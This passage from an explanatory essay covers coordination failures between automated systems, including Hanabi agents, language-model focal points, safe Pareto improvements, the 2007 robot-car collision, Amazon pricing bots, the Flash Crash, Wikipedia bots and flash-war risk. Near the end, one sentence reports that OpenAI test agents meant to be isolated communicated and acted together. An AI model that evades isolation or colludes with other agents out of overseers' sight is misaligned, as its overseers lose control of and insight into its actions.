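Other-Play prevents agents from learning many of these private meanings. Let J(π, ρ) be the expected score when policies π and ρ play together. Self-play maximises J(π, π), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, φ is one of the 120 ways to shuffle the names of the colours. When one agent hints "blue", its partner may see the hint as "red", so a special meaning for blue no longer helps. In the lever game, Other-Play leads agents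 to choose the 0.9 lever.

The extra task in the table makes each agent predict whether its cards are safe to play or discard. It also discourages private codes by encouraging agents to act on what they know about their cards.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 people from a board game club each play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting numbers, so success with such partners is a poor guide to success with strangers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem by testing how well coordination methods work when details of their implementation change.

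Programmers have to tell Other-Play which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these is computationally hard. They got competitive results without relabelling by training agents at several levels of reasoning at the same time. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discovered useful relabellings themselves. Other-Play also fails to remove some private codes. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

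Other-Play works best when both makers use it, which is the more serious limit for rivals. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on, but a shared learning rule is itself a convention. Hanabi players also share a single score, so these results provide little evidence about games in which each side prefers a different outcome.

### Can language models find focal points?

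Language models from different makers all learn from large amounts of human writing, so the same things may stand out to them. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were either to pick any answer, to guess what another player would pick, or to try to match another player's answer. The score was the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random guessing scores about 1.

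The main comparison used seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models matched each other more often than people did when both were told just to pick an option. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations to coordinate on the Nottingham questions, while the models tended to choose whichever option was central.

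More reasoning didn't reliably improve the models' scores and sometimes lowered them. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, even though Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the list. A better prompt helped much more. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or outperformed people on both sets of questions. Models from the same family also coordinated better than a mixed group, but that advantage wouldn't apply when the two sides use models from different makers.

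The same study included a game with some conflict of interest. Two players sit at a nine-by-nine board with disks on it, and each says who should get each disk. If they agree, the player they chose gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Both players want every disk, but giving each disk to the closer player is a natural focal point.

Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss play against recorded human choices. With no special instructions, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions both averaged 28.5 points. The people averaged 18.8 against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one, because the larger model got into fewer disputes. Instructing the larger model to be greedy lowered its average to 27.3, while instructing it to cooperate raised it to 29.1.

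These results suggest that position can settle a mild conflict even when the players have very different backgrounds. But Aharon and colleagues did not have two companies' models divide the disks, and the people whose choices were recorded couldn't react to the model or hold out for more. The penalty for a dispute was also only a fifth of a disk's value, whereas a confrontation between vehicles or weapons could do far more damage than the prize is worth.

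### Why talking may not settle it

Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and don't bind the sender. Cheap talk works well when both sides want the same thing. If A and B each liked the two concerts equally, A could say "Bach" and B would have no reason to go anywhere else.

Exchanging messages first works less well in Bach or Stravinsky, because each side wants to decide the outcome. Suppose both send one message at the same moment and follow the messages if they match. If the messages differ, they play the original game, where each expects two thirds of a point in the random equilibrium. Let *r* be the probability that B says "Bach". A, who prefers Bach, expects 2*r* + (2/3)(1 − *r*) from saying "Bach" and (1 − *r*) + (2/3)*r* from saying "Stravinsky". In the random equilibrium these are equal, so *r* is one fifth. Each side therefore names its favourite 80%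 of the time, compared with choosing it 67% of the time in the original game.

The two machines' messages differ 68% of the time, and when they do, the machines fail to settle on the same outcome in five games out of nine. Exchanging messages therefore lowers the overall failure rate from 56% to 38%. If they exchange more messages in the same way, each machine holds out more for its preferred outcome in the early rounds, and the failure rate never falls below one third.

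If only A can send a message, B does best to follow it, and they always meet. But then each side wants to speak first, which can turn into the race to commit described earlier. Repeating the game may not help either, according to *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an analysis by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, because a player may skip a meeting now to get a better one later. In the table above, A gives up 1 point by refusing to go to Stravinsky, but gains 1 point in every later round if B switches to Bach.

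Messages can also be false, as some were in the simulated nuclear crisis.

### Two standards of fairness

In the earlier dispute over radio channels, two systems clashed because each insisted on the share it considered fair. Different standards of fairness can cause a clash even when each system is willing to take less than it could get. Suppose two companies' fleets of survey drones must each follow one of two plans for sharing airspace. If they follow different plans, neither can fly safely and both get nothing.

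| Plan | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Lower of the two payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North plan | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| South plan | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

A's maker trained it to choose whatever gives the highest total, so A chooses the north plan, even though it would earn more from the south plan. B's maker trained it to help whoever is worse off, so B chooses the south plan and gives up 5 points. Because they choose different plans, both get 0.

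*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls this kind of conflict normative disagreement. It happens when makers independently train their systems on inconsistent welfare functions, which are rules for scoring how good an outcome is for everyone together. Any reasonable welfare function should be impartial, meaning it ignores which player is which, and should never choose an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for no one. These two requirements settle many symmetric problems, in which the players' positions are interchangeable. In asymmetric problems, like the airspace example, several reasonable welfare functions can meet both requirements and still recommend different outcomes.

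A system that accepts any offer is easy to exploit, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, so a system's makers or its training may give it a policy of rejecting unfair offers, even when refusal leaves it with nothing.

Experiments suggest that people's ideas of a fair offer depend partly on their upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research by Henrich and colleagues in which Western students' average offers were usually 42% to 48%, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Machines trained in different environments could differ more because, unlike people, they don't share an evolutionary history.

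More intelligence would not necessarily help two systems settle on one outcome. To choose between two standards of fairness, they need a further standard, and each choice favours one side, so the same disagreement can recur. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that today's developers may find it easier to agree than their systems would later, because the developers don't yet know which standard would favour them. It suggests joint training environments or tournaments, where developers could discover a clash between standards before it matters.

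### Making the clash cheaper

The parties can also leave their disagreement unresolved and make its consequences less severe. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this whatever the parties would otherwise have done, so they don't have to agree on who would have won or who ought to yield.

The advantage is clearest when both sides are confident. In Bach or Stravinsky, a coin toss would give each player 1.5 on average. But if A is sure that B will give way, A expects 2 and refuses the coin toss, and B may be just as sure that A will give way. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add that each player has a reason to claim this confidence even without having it.

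Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a representative, which could be an AI system, decide whether to claim the desert or refrain. By default both representatives have armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both claim the desert, there is a war. The countries could instead agree to send their representatives without armies:

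| Representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| A claims, B refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains, B claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries also tell their representatives to treat a clash without armies as if it were worth −5 to each side. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. If A's representative would have won the desert, it still does. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −5.

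Without that instruction, both representatives would always claim the desert, because claiming would be better whatever the other did. Each country would then get 1, so a country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2 would have a good reason to reject the agreement.

In the equilibrium where both representatives choose at random, each claims the desert one time in six, so war breaks out in 1 case out of 36. Disarming in this way raises each country's average payoff from 0.83 to 1. If the representatives claim the desert more often than that, wars are more frequent and the agreement is worth more.

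A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two related ideas, simulated conflict and surrogate goals. In simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a designer gives a system so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of what the owner values. For example, a company might build its negotiating system to give slightly more weight to preventing the deletion of a worthless file than to preventing an attack on the company's servers. A blackmailer could then get the same concessions by threatening the file, and if the system refused, the company would lose nothing important.

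### An example with payments

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that sometimes the parties don't need representatives with altered goals, if they can make binding agreements to pay each other. In their version of chicken, each player can dare or swerve, and B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never normally concede, because swerving always pays it more. Before acting, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They have already committed to act on the result as follows:

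| What they write | Ordinary payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Since all the payoffs change in the same way, neither player has a new reason to write "dare" or "swerve". No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. But the players must actually crash in 5 out of 12 clashes, so that clashing stays as unattractive as before relative to the other outcomes.

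Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and larger in tests on randomly generated games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that if the players can sell an outsider a contract that depends on what they write, improvements exist in almost every game except those of pure conflict, such as matching pennies.

### When it works, and the objections

Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument assumes that the representatives ignore any action that is worse than some other action no matter what the rival does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The countries must also be able to see and trust each other's instructions, and each instruction must apply only if the other side has given a matching one. Otherwise, one country could disarm while the other invaded.

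Focal points are a problem for the assumption that labels don't affect play. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context can affect how people play, but reply that any relevant context should count as part of the game. This keeps the theorem valid but doesn't settle whether a real system would treat a simulated war exactly like a real one. It seems particularly doubtful that language models would, since Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their crisis advice when asked the same question with the options reordered.

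Making conflict less damaging may also encourage bolder demands, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. Suppose a system would normally demand 50% of some resource, but demands 60% because it expects an agreement to ensure that any conflict is simulated. If its rival has not joined the agreement, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants systems to set their demands as if no such agreement were available, but says it is still unclear what this condition should require or how rivals could check it.

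The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a partial solution in which programs renegotiate after their demands clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this can guarantee that no party does worse than if it had fully given in to the other's demands, provided the parties hold certain beliefs about how rivals outside the agreement would behave. This guarantee is modest, but even giving in completely could be far better than war.

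Checking whether a rival has kept its promises is harder for armed states than for companies under a common court. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. A state might notice that its neighbour had kept an army it promised to disband, but not that the neighbour's software secretly assigned a harmless clash a value of 1 instead of −5.

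The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that people or earlier systems may rule them out by accident. A developer might forbid its system from changing its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human was available. The group has also found that current models mostly reason poorly about these agreements, even with plenty of background material, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

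## What has happened when autonomous machines met unprepared for each other?

Methods for settling on one outcome work only if each machine recognises that the other is also making decisions. In a well-documented collision between two robot cars, neither car recognised this about the other.

On 3 November 2007, MIT's car Talos and Cornell's car Skynet bumped into each other at walking pace on a former air force base in Victorville, California. They were competing in the Urban Challenge, a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. For the first time, 11 full-size autonomous vehicles shared a road network with each other and with human drivers. The robots had to follow California's traffic rules, and a DARPA employee drove behind each one in a chase car, ready to pause it by radio.

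The two teams then combined their cars' logs and wrote a joint account, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008). Daniel Huttenlocher, a co-author, later co-wrote *The Age of AI*.

Skynet reached the intersection first and began turning onto a one-way road called Main Circuit. It stopped, reversed toward the stop line, drove forward a little and stopped again. Talos came up from behind, went around Skynet's chase car and pulled left to pass Skynet as well. Talos was turning right, close in front of Skynet, when Skynet moved forward and the cars touched.

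### Why Skynet stopped, reversed and started again

Skynet's software calculated the edges of its lane by joining GPS points with straight lines. On this sharp turn, those lines cut off part of the real lane, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Small errors in the laser readings were then enough to make the turn look impossible, so Skynet kept tapping its brakes.

The software next matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and registered an obstacle that wasn't there. It deleted the false obstacle after about two seconds, but by then it had classified the lane as blocked and started a recovery procedure. Skynet reversed, then tried the turn again while ignoring small obstacles. When that failed, it also ignored the lane boundaries, but still found no way through. Its programmers had ruled out a second reverse to keep the car from going back and forth forever, so it waited.

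Just as Talos pulled out to pass, another small change in the readings made the path look clear, and Skynet drove on. Its planner ignored Talos, which was outside Skynet's lane and planned path. Skynet's side sensors gave only a rough position for Talos and no speed.

### Why Talos treated a car as an obstacle

Talos's software divided everything it detected into static obstacles and moving objects, which the team called tracks. It didn't try to recognise cars. It predicted where each track would go and kept Talos out of the area in front of it. It made no predictions for static obstacles and looked for a way around them.

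MIT's team had earlier tried to identify vehicles by their size and position. On a test run in June 2007, sensor noise made Talos briefly lose track of a car at an intersection. When the car reappeared, the software treated it as a new arrival, and Talos went first when it should have waited. The team then replaced "vehicle" and "non-vehicle" with the two simpler categories.

Talos counted an object as moving only if its measured speed was at least 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h. The threshold was this high because still objects can seem to move when the sensor is moving. Suppose that as Talos approaches a barrier, the visible part grows from 2 metres to 4 metres in one second. The middle of the visible part shifts by 1 metre, so a program that follows the middle will measure a speed of 1 metre per second. A patch of wall seen through a gap can also look like a passing car. With a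 lower threshold, Talos would have repeatedly braked for walls.

Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres per second, half the threshold, so Talos's software represented it as a cluster of static obstacles. The cluster's position kept changing, but that was not unusual, since the visible shape of real barriers changed too. MIT's programmers had also assumed that obstacles inside an intersection would be things like signposts and traffic islands, so Talos didn't leave the extra space in front of and behind Skynet that it would have left around a car in a queue. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that Talos would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than the threshold.

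Talos was in this position only because a bug made its lane 3 metres too wide on the left. Without the extra width, it would have queued behind the chase car. Instead it drove alongside, stopped when Skynet reversed onto the spot Talos was heading for, and continued when Skynet moved away. At the stop line, Talos detected no moving vehicles, so it set off on a path that would have worked if Skynet had stayed still.

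The logs show how little time was left once the cars began to react:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second before contact | Skynet begins to track Talos as a moving obstacle |
| 0.55 seconds before | Talos's planner finds that its path is no longer safe |
| 0.5 seconds before | Talos is now too close for Skynet to sense properly, so Skynet assumes it will keep its speed and direction |
| 0.4 seconds before | DARPA pauses Talos, which is coasting |
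| Contact | Talos is moving at 1.5 metres per second |
| 0.75 seconds after | Talos comes to rest |

In an emergency, Talos braked as hard as it could but kept the steering from its last workable path, which in this case turned it toward Skynet. Its planner ruled out crossing the lane boundary on the left, although there was no oncoming traffic. Skynet had barriers on its right and didn't change speed or direction before the impact. Both cars had only minor scrapes and finished the race. According to MIT News' *MIT finishes fourth in DARPA challenge for robotic vehicles*, the organisers called the collision a "no-fault accident".

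### Three causes

Apart from the bug, Fletcher and colleagues trace the collision to three weaknesses. The first was in how the cars turned raw sensor readings into objects. Cornell's software estimated which readings belonged to which object, and wrong estimates produced phantom obstacles. MIT's software waited for strong evidence before it reported movement, so it missed slow cars. These errors made each other worse. A phantom obstacle caused Skynet to stop and start, and because Talos needed strong evidence of movement, it didn't predict that Skynet would start again. If MIT had tested Talos only against copies of itself, it might never have met a car that reversed in a clear intersection.

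The second weakness was that neither car anticipated what the other would do. People usually assume that a stopped car with a driver in it may move off. Earlier in the race, while Skynet was paused in the wrong lane, a DARPA driver went up onto the curb instead of passing in front of it, although the road had enough room.

The third was that both cars gave too much weight to lane boundaries and too little to their distance from each other. Skynet lingered in the intersection because its lane looked too narrow, and Talos cut in close to Skynet to enter its new lane at the right angle.

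The collision therefore resulted from misprediction, not from a game of chicken in which both sides held their course. Talos planned as if Skynet would stay where it was, and Skynet made no useful prediction about Talos until the last second. A convention about who goes first wouldn't have helped, because neither program was applying such a rule to the other car.

People had written the rules that mattered here, and with both teams' logs they could explain nearly every decision. The incident didn't require the incomprehensible machine logic that *The Age of AI* describes. Before the race, though, neither team had the other's logs or any particular reason to think that these rules would clash.

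### Seven incidents in one race

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the six-hour race:

| Time into race | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 min | Skynet, XAV-250 and Ben | Skynet passed a queue and met two oncoming cars. DARPA stepped in. |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben and Knight Rider | Ben began moving into a lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider. DARPA paused Ben too. |
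| 2 h 00 min | Caroline and Talos | Caroline turned across Talos's path. Talos began an emergency stop, and DARPA paused both. |
| 3 h 00 min | Caroline and Talos | Talos treated the slowly approaching Caroline as a static obstacle, and they collided. |
| 4 h 00 min | Odin and Talos | Both entered an intersection, and Talos braked and swerved. |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet and Talos | They collided. |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben and Talos | Talos turned across Ben's path as Ben moved off. Ben stopped. |

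Talos misread a slow car as a static obstacle in both collisions and in the last close call. The encounters with Odin and Ben had a second cause, which was how Talos decided whether to wait for an approaching car. It estimated the car's time to contact, roughly its distance divided by its speed. A car 20 metres away approaching at 5 metres per second has a time to contact of 4 seconds. If the car stopped, its time to contact became infinite, so Talos decided it could go.

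But a car that stops at an intersection may be about to start again. Both times, Talos waited, the other car stopped, and then both set off. These two cases are closer to coordination failures, since either car could have gone first as long as the other waited.

The list of seven incidents comes from the race webcast and the vehicles' logs. MIT's team had full logs of Talos's close calls, so Talos's involvement in five of the seven doesn't prove it was the most dangerous car. Fletcher and colleagues also point out that the robots handled many similarly complex situations without trouble.

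### What might have prevented the collision

Human drivers in difficult situations often make eye contact to check that they understand each other. DARPA's drivers couldn't do this with the robots and told the organisers they had watched the front wheels instead. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that autonomous cars could send each other their intended paths by radio, but they say many cars would lack the equipment and some would send inaccurate data. They add that sharing paths wouldn't help in "uncollaborative environments such as defense", where a rival might block the signals and has no reason to announce its plans.

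Another remedy is to combine direct recognition of vehicles with tracking of moving objects. When the researchers ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings, it found Skynet and the chase car in only some of the frames and mistook trees for vehicles. Even a perfect detector would have shown only what Skynet was doing at that moment. The researchers recommend leaving a generous space around a car that keeps stopping and starting, unless there is another source of information about its plans. They also propose letting a car cross lane boundaries in an emergency, and including details in digital maps such as how close oncoming traffic is.

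More recent cars have interacted in unexpected ways even when one company built them all. In August 2024, people living near a car park in San Francisco complained that Waymo's driverless taxis were honking at each other at night. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed toward them at low speed, and hadn't expected this to happen so often in its own car parks. The rule worked well in ordinary traffic but became a nuisance when dozens of cars following it were parking together, so Waymo changed the software.

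### Two programs that raised each other's prices

The cars collided within seconds of misreading each other. Other programs have interacted for weeks before anyone noticed a problem.

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies cost as little as $35.54, according to his blog post, reproduced in math-fun's *Algorithmic traders gone wild*.

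Eisen watched the prices and worked out how the two sellers set them. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one (The Register, 2011). Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268. At that rate, a price doubles roughly every three days, and a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in 52 days.

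The lowest price Eisen first saw was $1,730,045.91. If that was profnath's price, bordeebook's next price would have been about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would have raised it to $23.7 million, which matches the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Profnath then noticed and lowered its price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011).

Each rule made sense by itself. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, that bordeebook didn't have one and would have to buy it after receiving an order. If so, bordeebook needed to charge more than profnath to make a profit. Both rules would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

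Each program used its rival's latest price but did not model how the rival would respond to its own. A very simple model of the rival would have revealed the problem, since prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. If each seller had undercut the other by 0.17%, the product would have been below 1, and prices would have halved about every 204 rounds.

A maximum price would also have stopped the loop, but neither program seems to have had one. Even after profnath stepped in, bordeebook's program apparently kept following its rule. The Daily Parker's *Amazon's $24m book* (2011) gives the prices when Eisen published his post as $106 and $135, a ratio of about 1.27.

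### The Flash Crash

A similar loop may have contributed to the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, published the official account that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of it.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

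High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long, bought many of the contracts at first. About ten minutes later they began selling them to reduce their holdings (The Economist, *What caused the flash crash*, 2010). This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The traders' programs also began buying from and selling to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At its 9% target, the fund's program would respond to that volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts, roughly 12 times as many as the traders had added to their holdings. The fund probably used volume to set its pace because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here the traders' programs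 were passing the same contracts among themselves.

The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to passages of the official report in Mother Jones (2010). By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

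Many individual shares kept falling. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Some of these trades used stub quotes, absurd prices that dealers post only because they must quote something. By 3:08 p.m., most prices were close to normal again.

### Disputes about the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation didn't convince everyone in the industry. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders designed to trade immediately at the prices on offer. If that is right, the fund's program was waiting for buyers instead of selling at lower and lower prices to trade at once. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the fund's orders were designed to trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the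 usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Other researchers found unusual patterns of orders in the hours before the crash.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. Such orders can mislead programs that treat the number of waiting orders as a sign of where prices are going. The authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash, though how much is still disputed. He pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing" the following year.

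Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three previous days, using records of every E-mini trade. When prices fell, the programs of the most active high-frequency traders responded to prices much as they had on ordinary days, but they met a much larger seller. Together with slower traders of the same general type, these traders never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

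The crash is therefore weaker evidence about machines misreading each other than the Amazon prices are. Kirilenko and colleagues point to theories in which a large enough sell-off can crash any market whose dealers have limited capacity to take on risk, whether or not those dealers are programs. The loop between volume and selling may have made the fall faster and deeper, but researchers can't rerun the afternoon without the loop to check.

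### Why stopping both sides helped

The official report, as quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), concluded that a pause gives people time to reconsider and "algorithms" time "to reset their parameters". From June 2010, if the share price of any of many large companies moved by 10% or more within five minutes, US exchanges halted trading in that company's shares for five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing this with a system called limit up–limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

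These rules work even when nobody knows which program is at fault. They also stop every trader on the exchange at once, so nobody loses by being the only one to pause. DARPA's staff had a similar power over the cars, but they used it only 0.4 seconds before contact, which was too late. If two armed forces' systems were reacting to each other, there would be no equivalent of the exchange to stop both.

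### Did Wikipedia's bots really fight?

Unlike the Flash Crash, some apparent conflicts between programs have been mostly harmless. Wikipedia's editors use programs called bots for routine work such as fixing links and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, across 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for each human editor reverting other humans. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years.

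Tsvetkova and colleagues noted that bots make far more edits than people, so these totals don't show that bots fight more. They also thought the conflict had probably ended by the time they wrote, because Wikipedia had changed how it stored links between languages. Press coverage was less cautious, and the World Economic Forum's *What warring Wikipedia bots tell us about our robot future* raised the possibility that systems from two countries could fight in a similar way over borders or food stores.

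In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker, two researchers with long experience as Wikipedia editors, then examined about 562,000 reverts between bots on articles in seven languages, up to 2016. In 94% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit.

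Most of this was maintenance. For example, in February 2009 a person changed the spacing around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a page that redirected readers to it. Months later, another person changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the same page. This appears in the data as DarknessBot undoing Xqbot's work, but both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and only the people who renamed the article disagreed.

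Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflict between bots. The worst case lasted four days in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references, and CyberBot II damaged them again. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer learned of the problem, switched the bot off and fixed it.

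Another, slower conflict lasted from April 2010 to October 2012, even though the two bots' developers had no real disagreement about what the pages should contain. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote its links in a long form, which FrescoBot shortened every month or two.

The estimates have some weaknesses. Geiger and Halfaker sorted most reverts by the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits, and these descriptions can be wrong. CyberBot II, for instance, described its deletions as rescuing sources. The researchers checked samples of the actual edits to reduce this problem. Both had also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code so others could check the results.

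A machine that had to infer a rival's aims from its actions would face the same difficulty as the original study. A long series of reverts can come from opposite goals, a bug, or two programs cooperating on a task that people keep changing. A count of past actions can't distinguish these explanations, and each calls for a different response. Wikipedia's editors could read the bots' stated purposes and contact their developers, but rivals can rarely do either.

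Unplanned contact between machines can also lead to cooperation that their makers don't want. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI test agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated and acted together.

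## Could armed machines escalate a conflict that neither side wanted?

The robot cars in the desert were only scraped, and the Amazon sellers could lower their prices again. But armed machines that misread each other could do irreversible damage, and their governments might then continue the fight.

Escalation can happen against a government's wishes in two ways. In accidental escalation, nobody meant to take the first step, as when a fault launches a missile. In inadvertent escalation, a commander takes the step deliberately but doesn't expect the other side to see it as a provocation. Autonomous weapons blur this distinction, because a government that sends armed drones on patrol may not have ordered the shots they fire.

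### How it could happen

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, warned in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, had made much the same argument. It has five steps:

1. Two rivals place weapons near each other that can respond to an attack without waiting for a person.
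2. Each side has tested its own weapons, but nobody has tested the two sides' weapons together.
3. Something unexpected happens. A sensor might take a flash of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a machine might swerve or break down.
4. One side's machines respond, the other side's machines respond to that, and the exchange grows faster than people can follow it.
5. When people do look, they can't tell whether the other side ordered the first shot, allowed its software to choose it, or suffered an accident. Each government assumes the worst and orders a real attack.

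The fourth step can happen even if neither machine is aggressive. Suppose two forces are jamming each other's radios, and each responds to the other's last action with one that is 5% weaker. If both measure accurately, the jamming halves about every 14 responses. But if each overestimates the other's last action by 10%, each response is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 times as strong as the one before. The jamming then doubles about every 16 responses, which takes eight seconds at half a second per response. Both makers designed their rule to de-escalate, and each could show in tests that it does.

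This is one of several fears about AI and war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also lists the danger that governments will misjudge how AI has changed the balance of power, and that planners will rely on brittle recommendations they can't inspect. Both of these involve slower decisions that people make.

### How good is the evidence for each step?

The first two steps describe ordinary military practice. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, and rival armed forces don't let each other test their weapons.

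There are real cases of the third step. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missile launches after its satellites picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. The crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf had only seconds in March 2003, when its software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. They fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the software. Britain and the United States were allies, so the mistake did not lead to military action between them, but the same mistake about a rival's aircraft during a crisis might.

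Most of the evidence for the fourth step comes from automated trading. It is weaker than people often suppose, because a very large sale might have caused the Flash Crash without programs reacting to each other in a loop. No publicly known case involves two countries' weapons triggering each other in this way. Autonomous weapons have appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but those wars had already started, so these cases can't show whether such weapons would start one.

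The fifth step is the most doubtful part of the argument. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan. India took two days to admit it. Pakistan protested but didn't retaliate, even though the two countries have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. Nobody died, the missile carried no warhead, and the two countries weren't already in a crisis. Pakistan might have been less patient in worse circumstances, but the case shows that a government can see an unexplained shot and wait.

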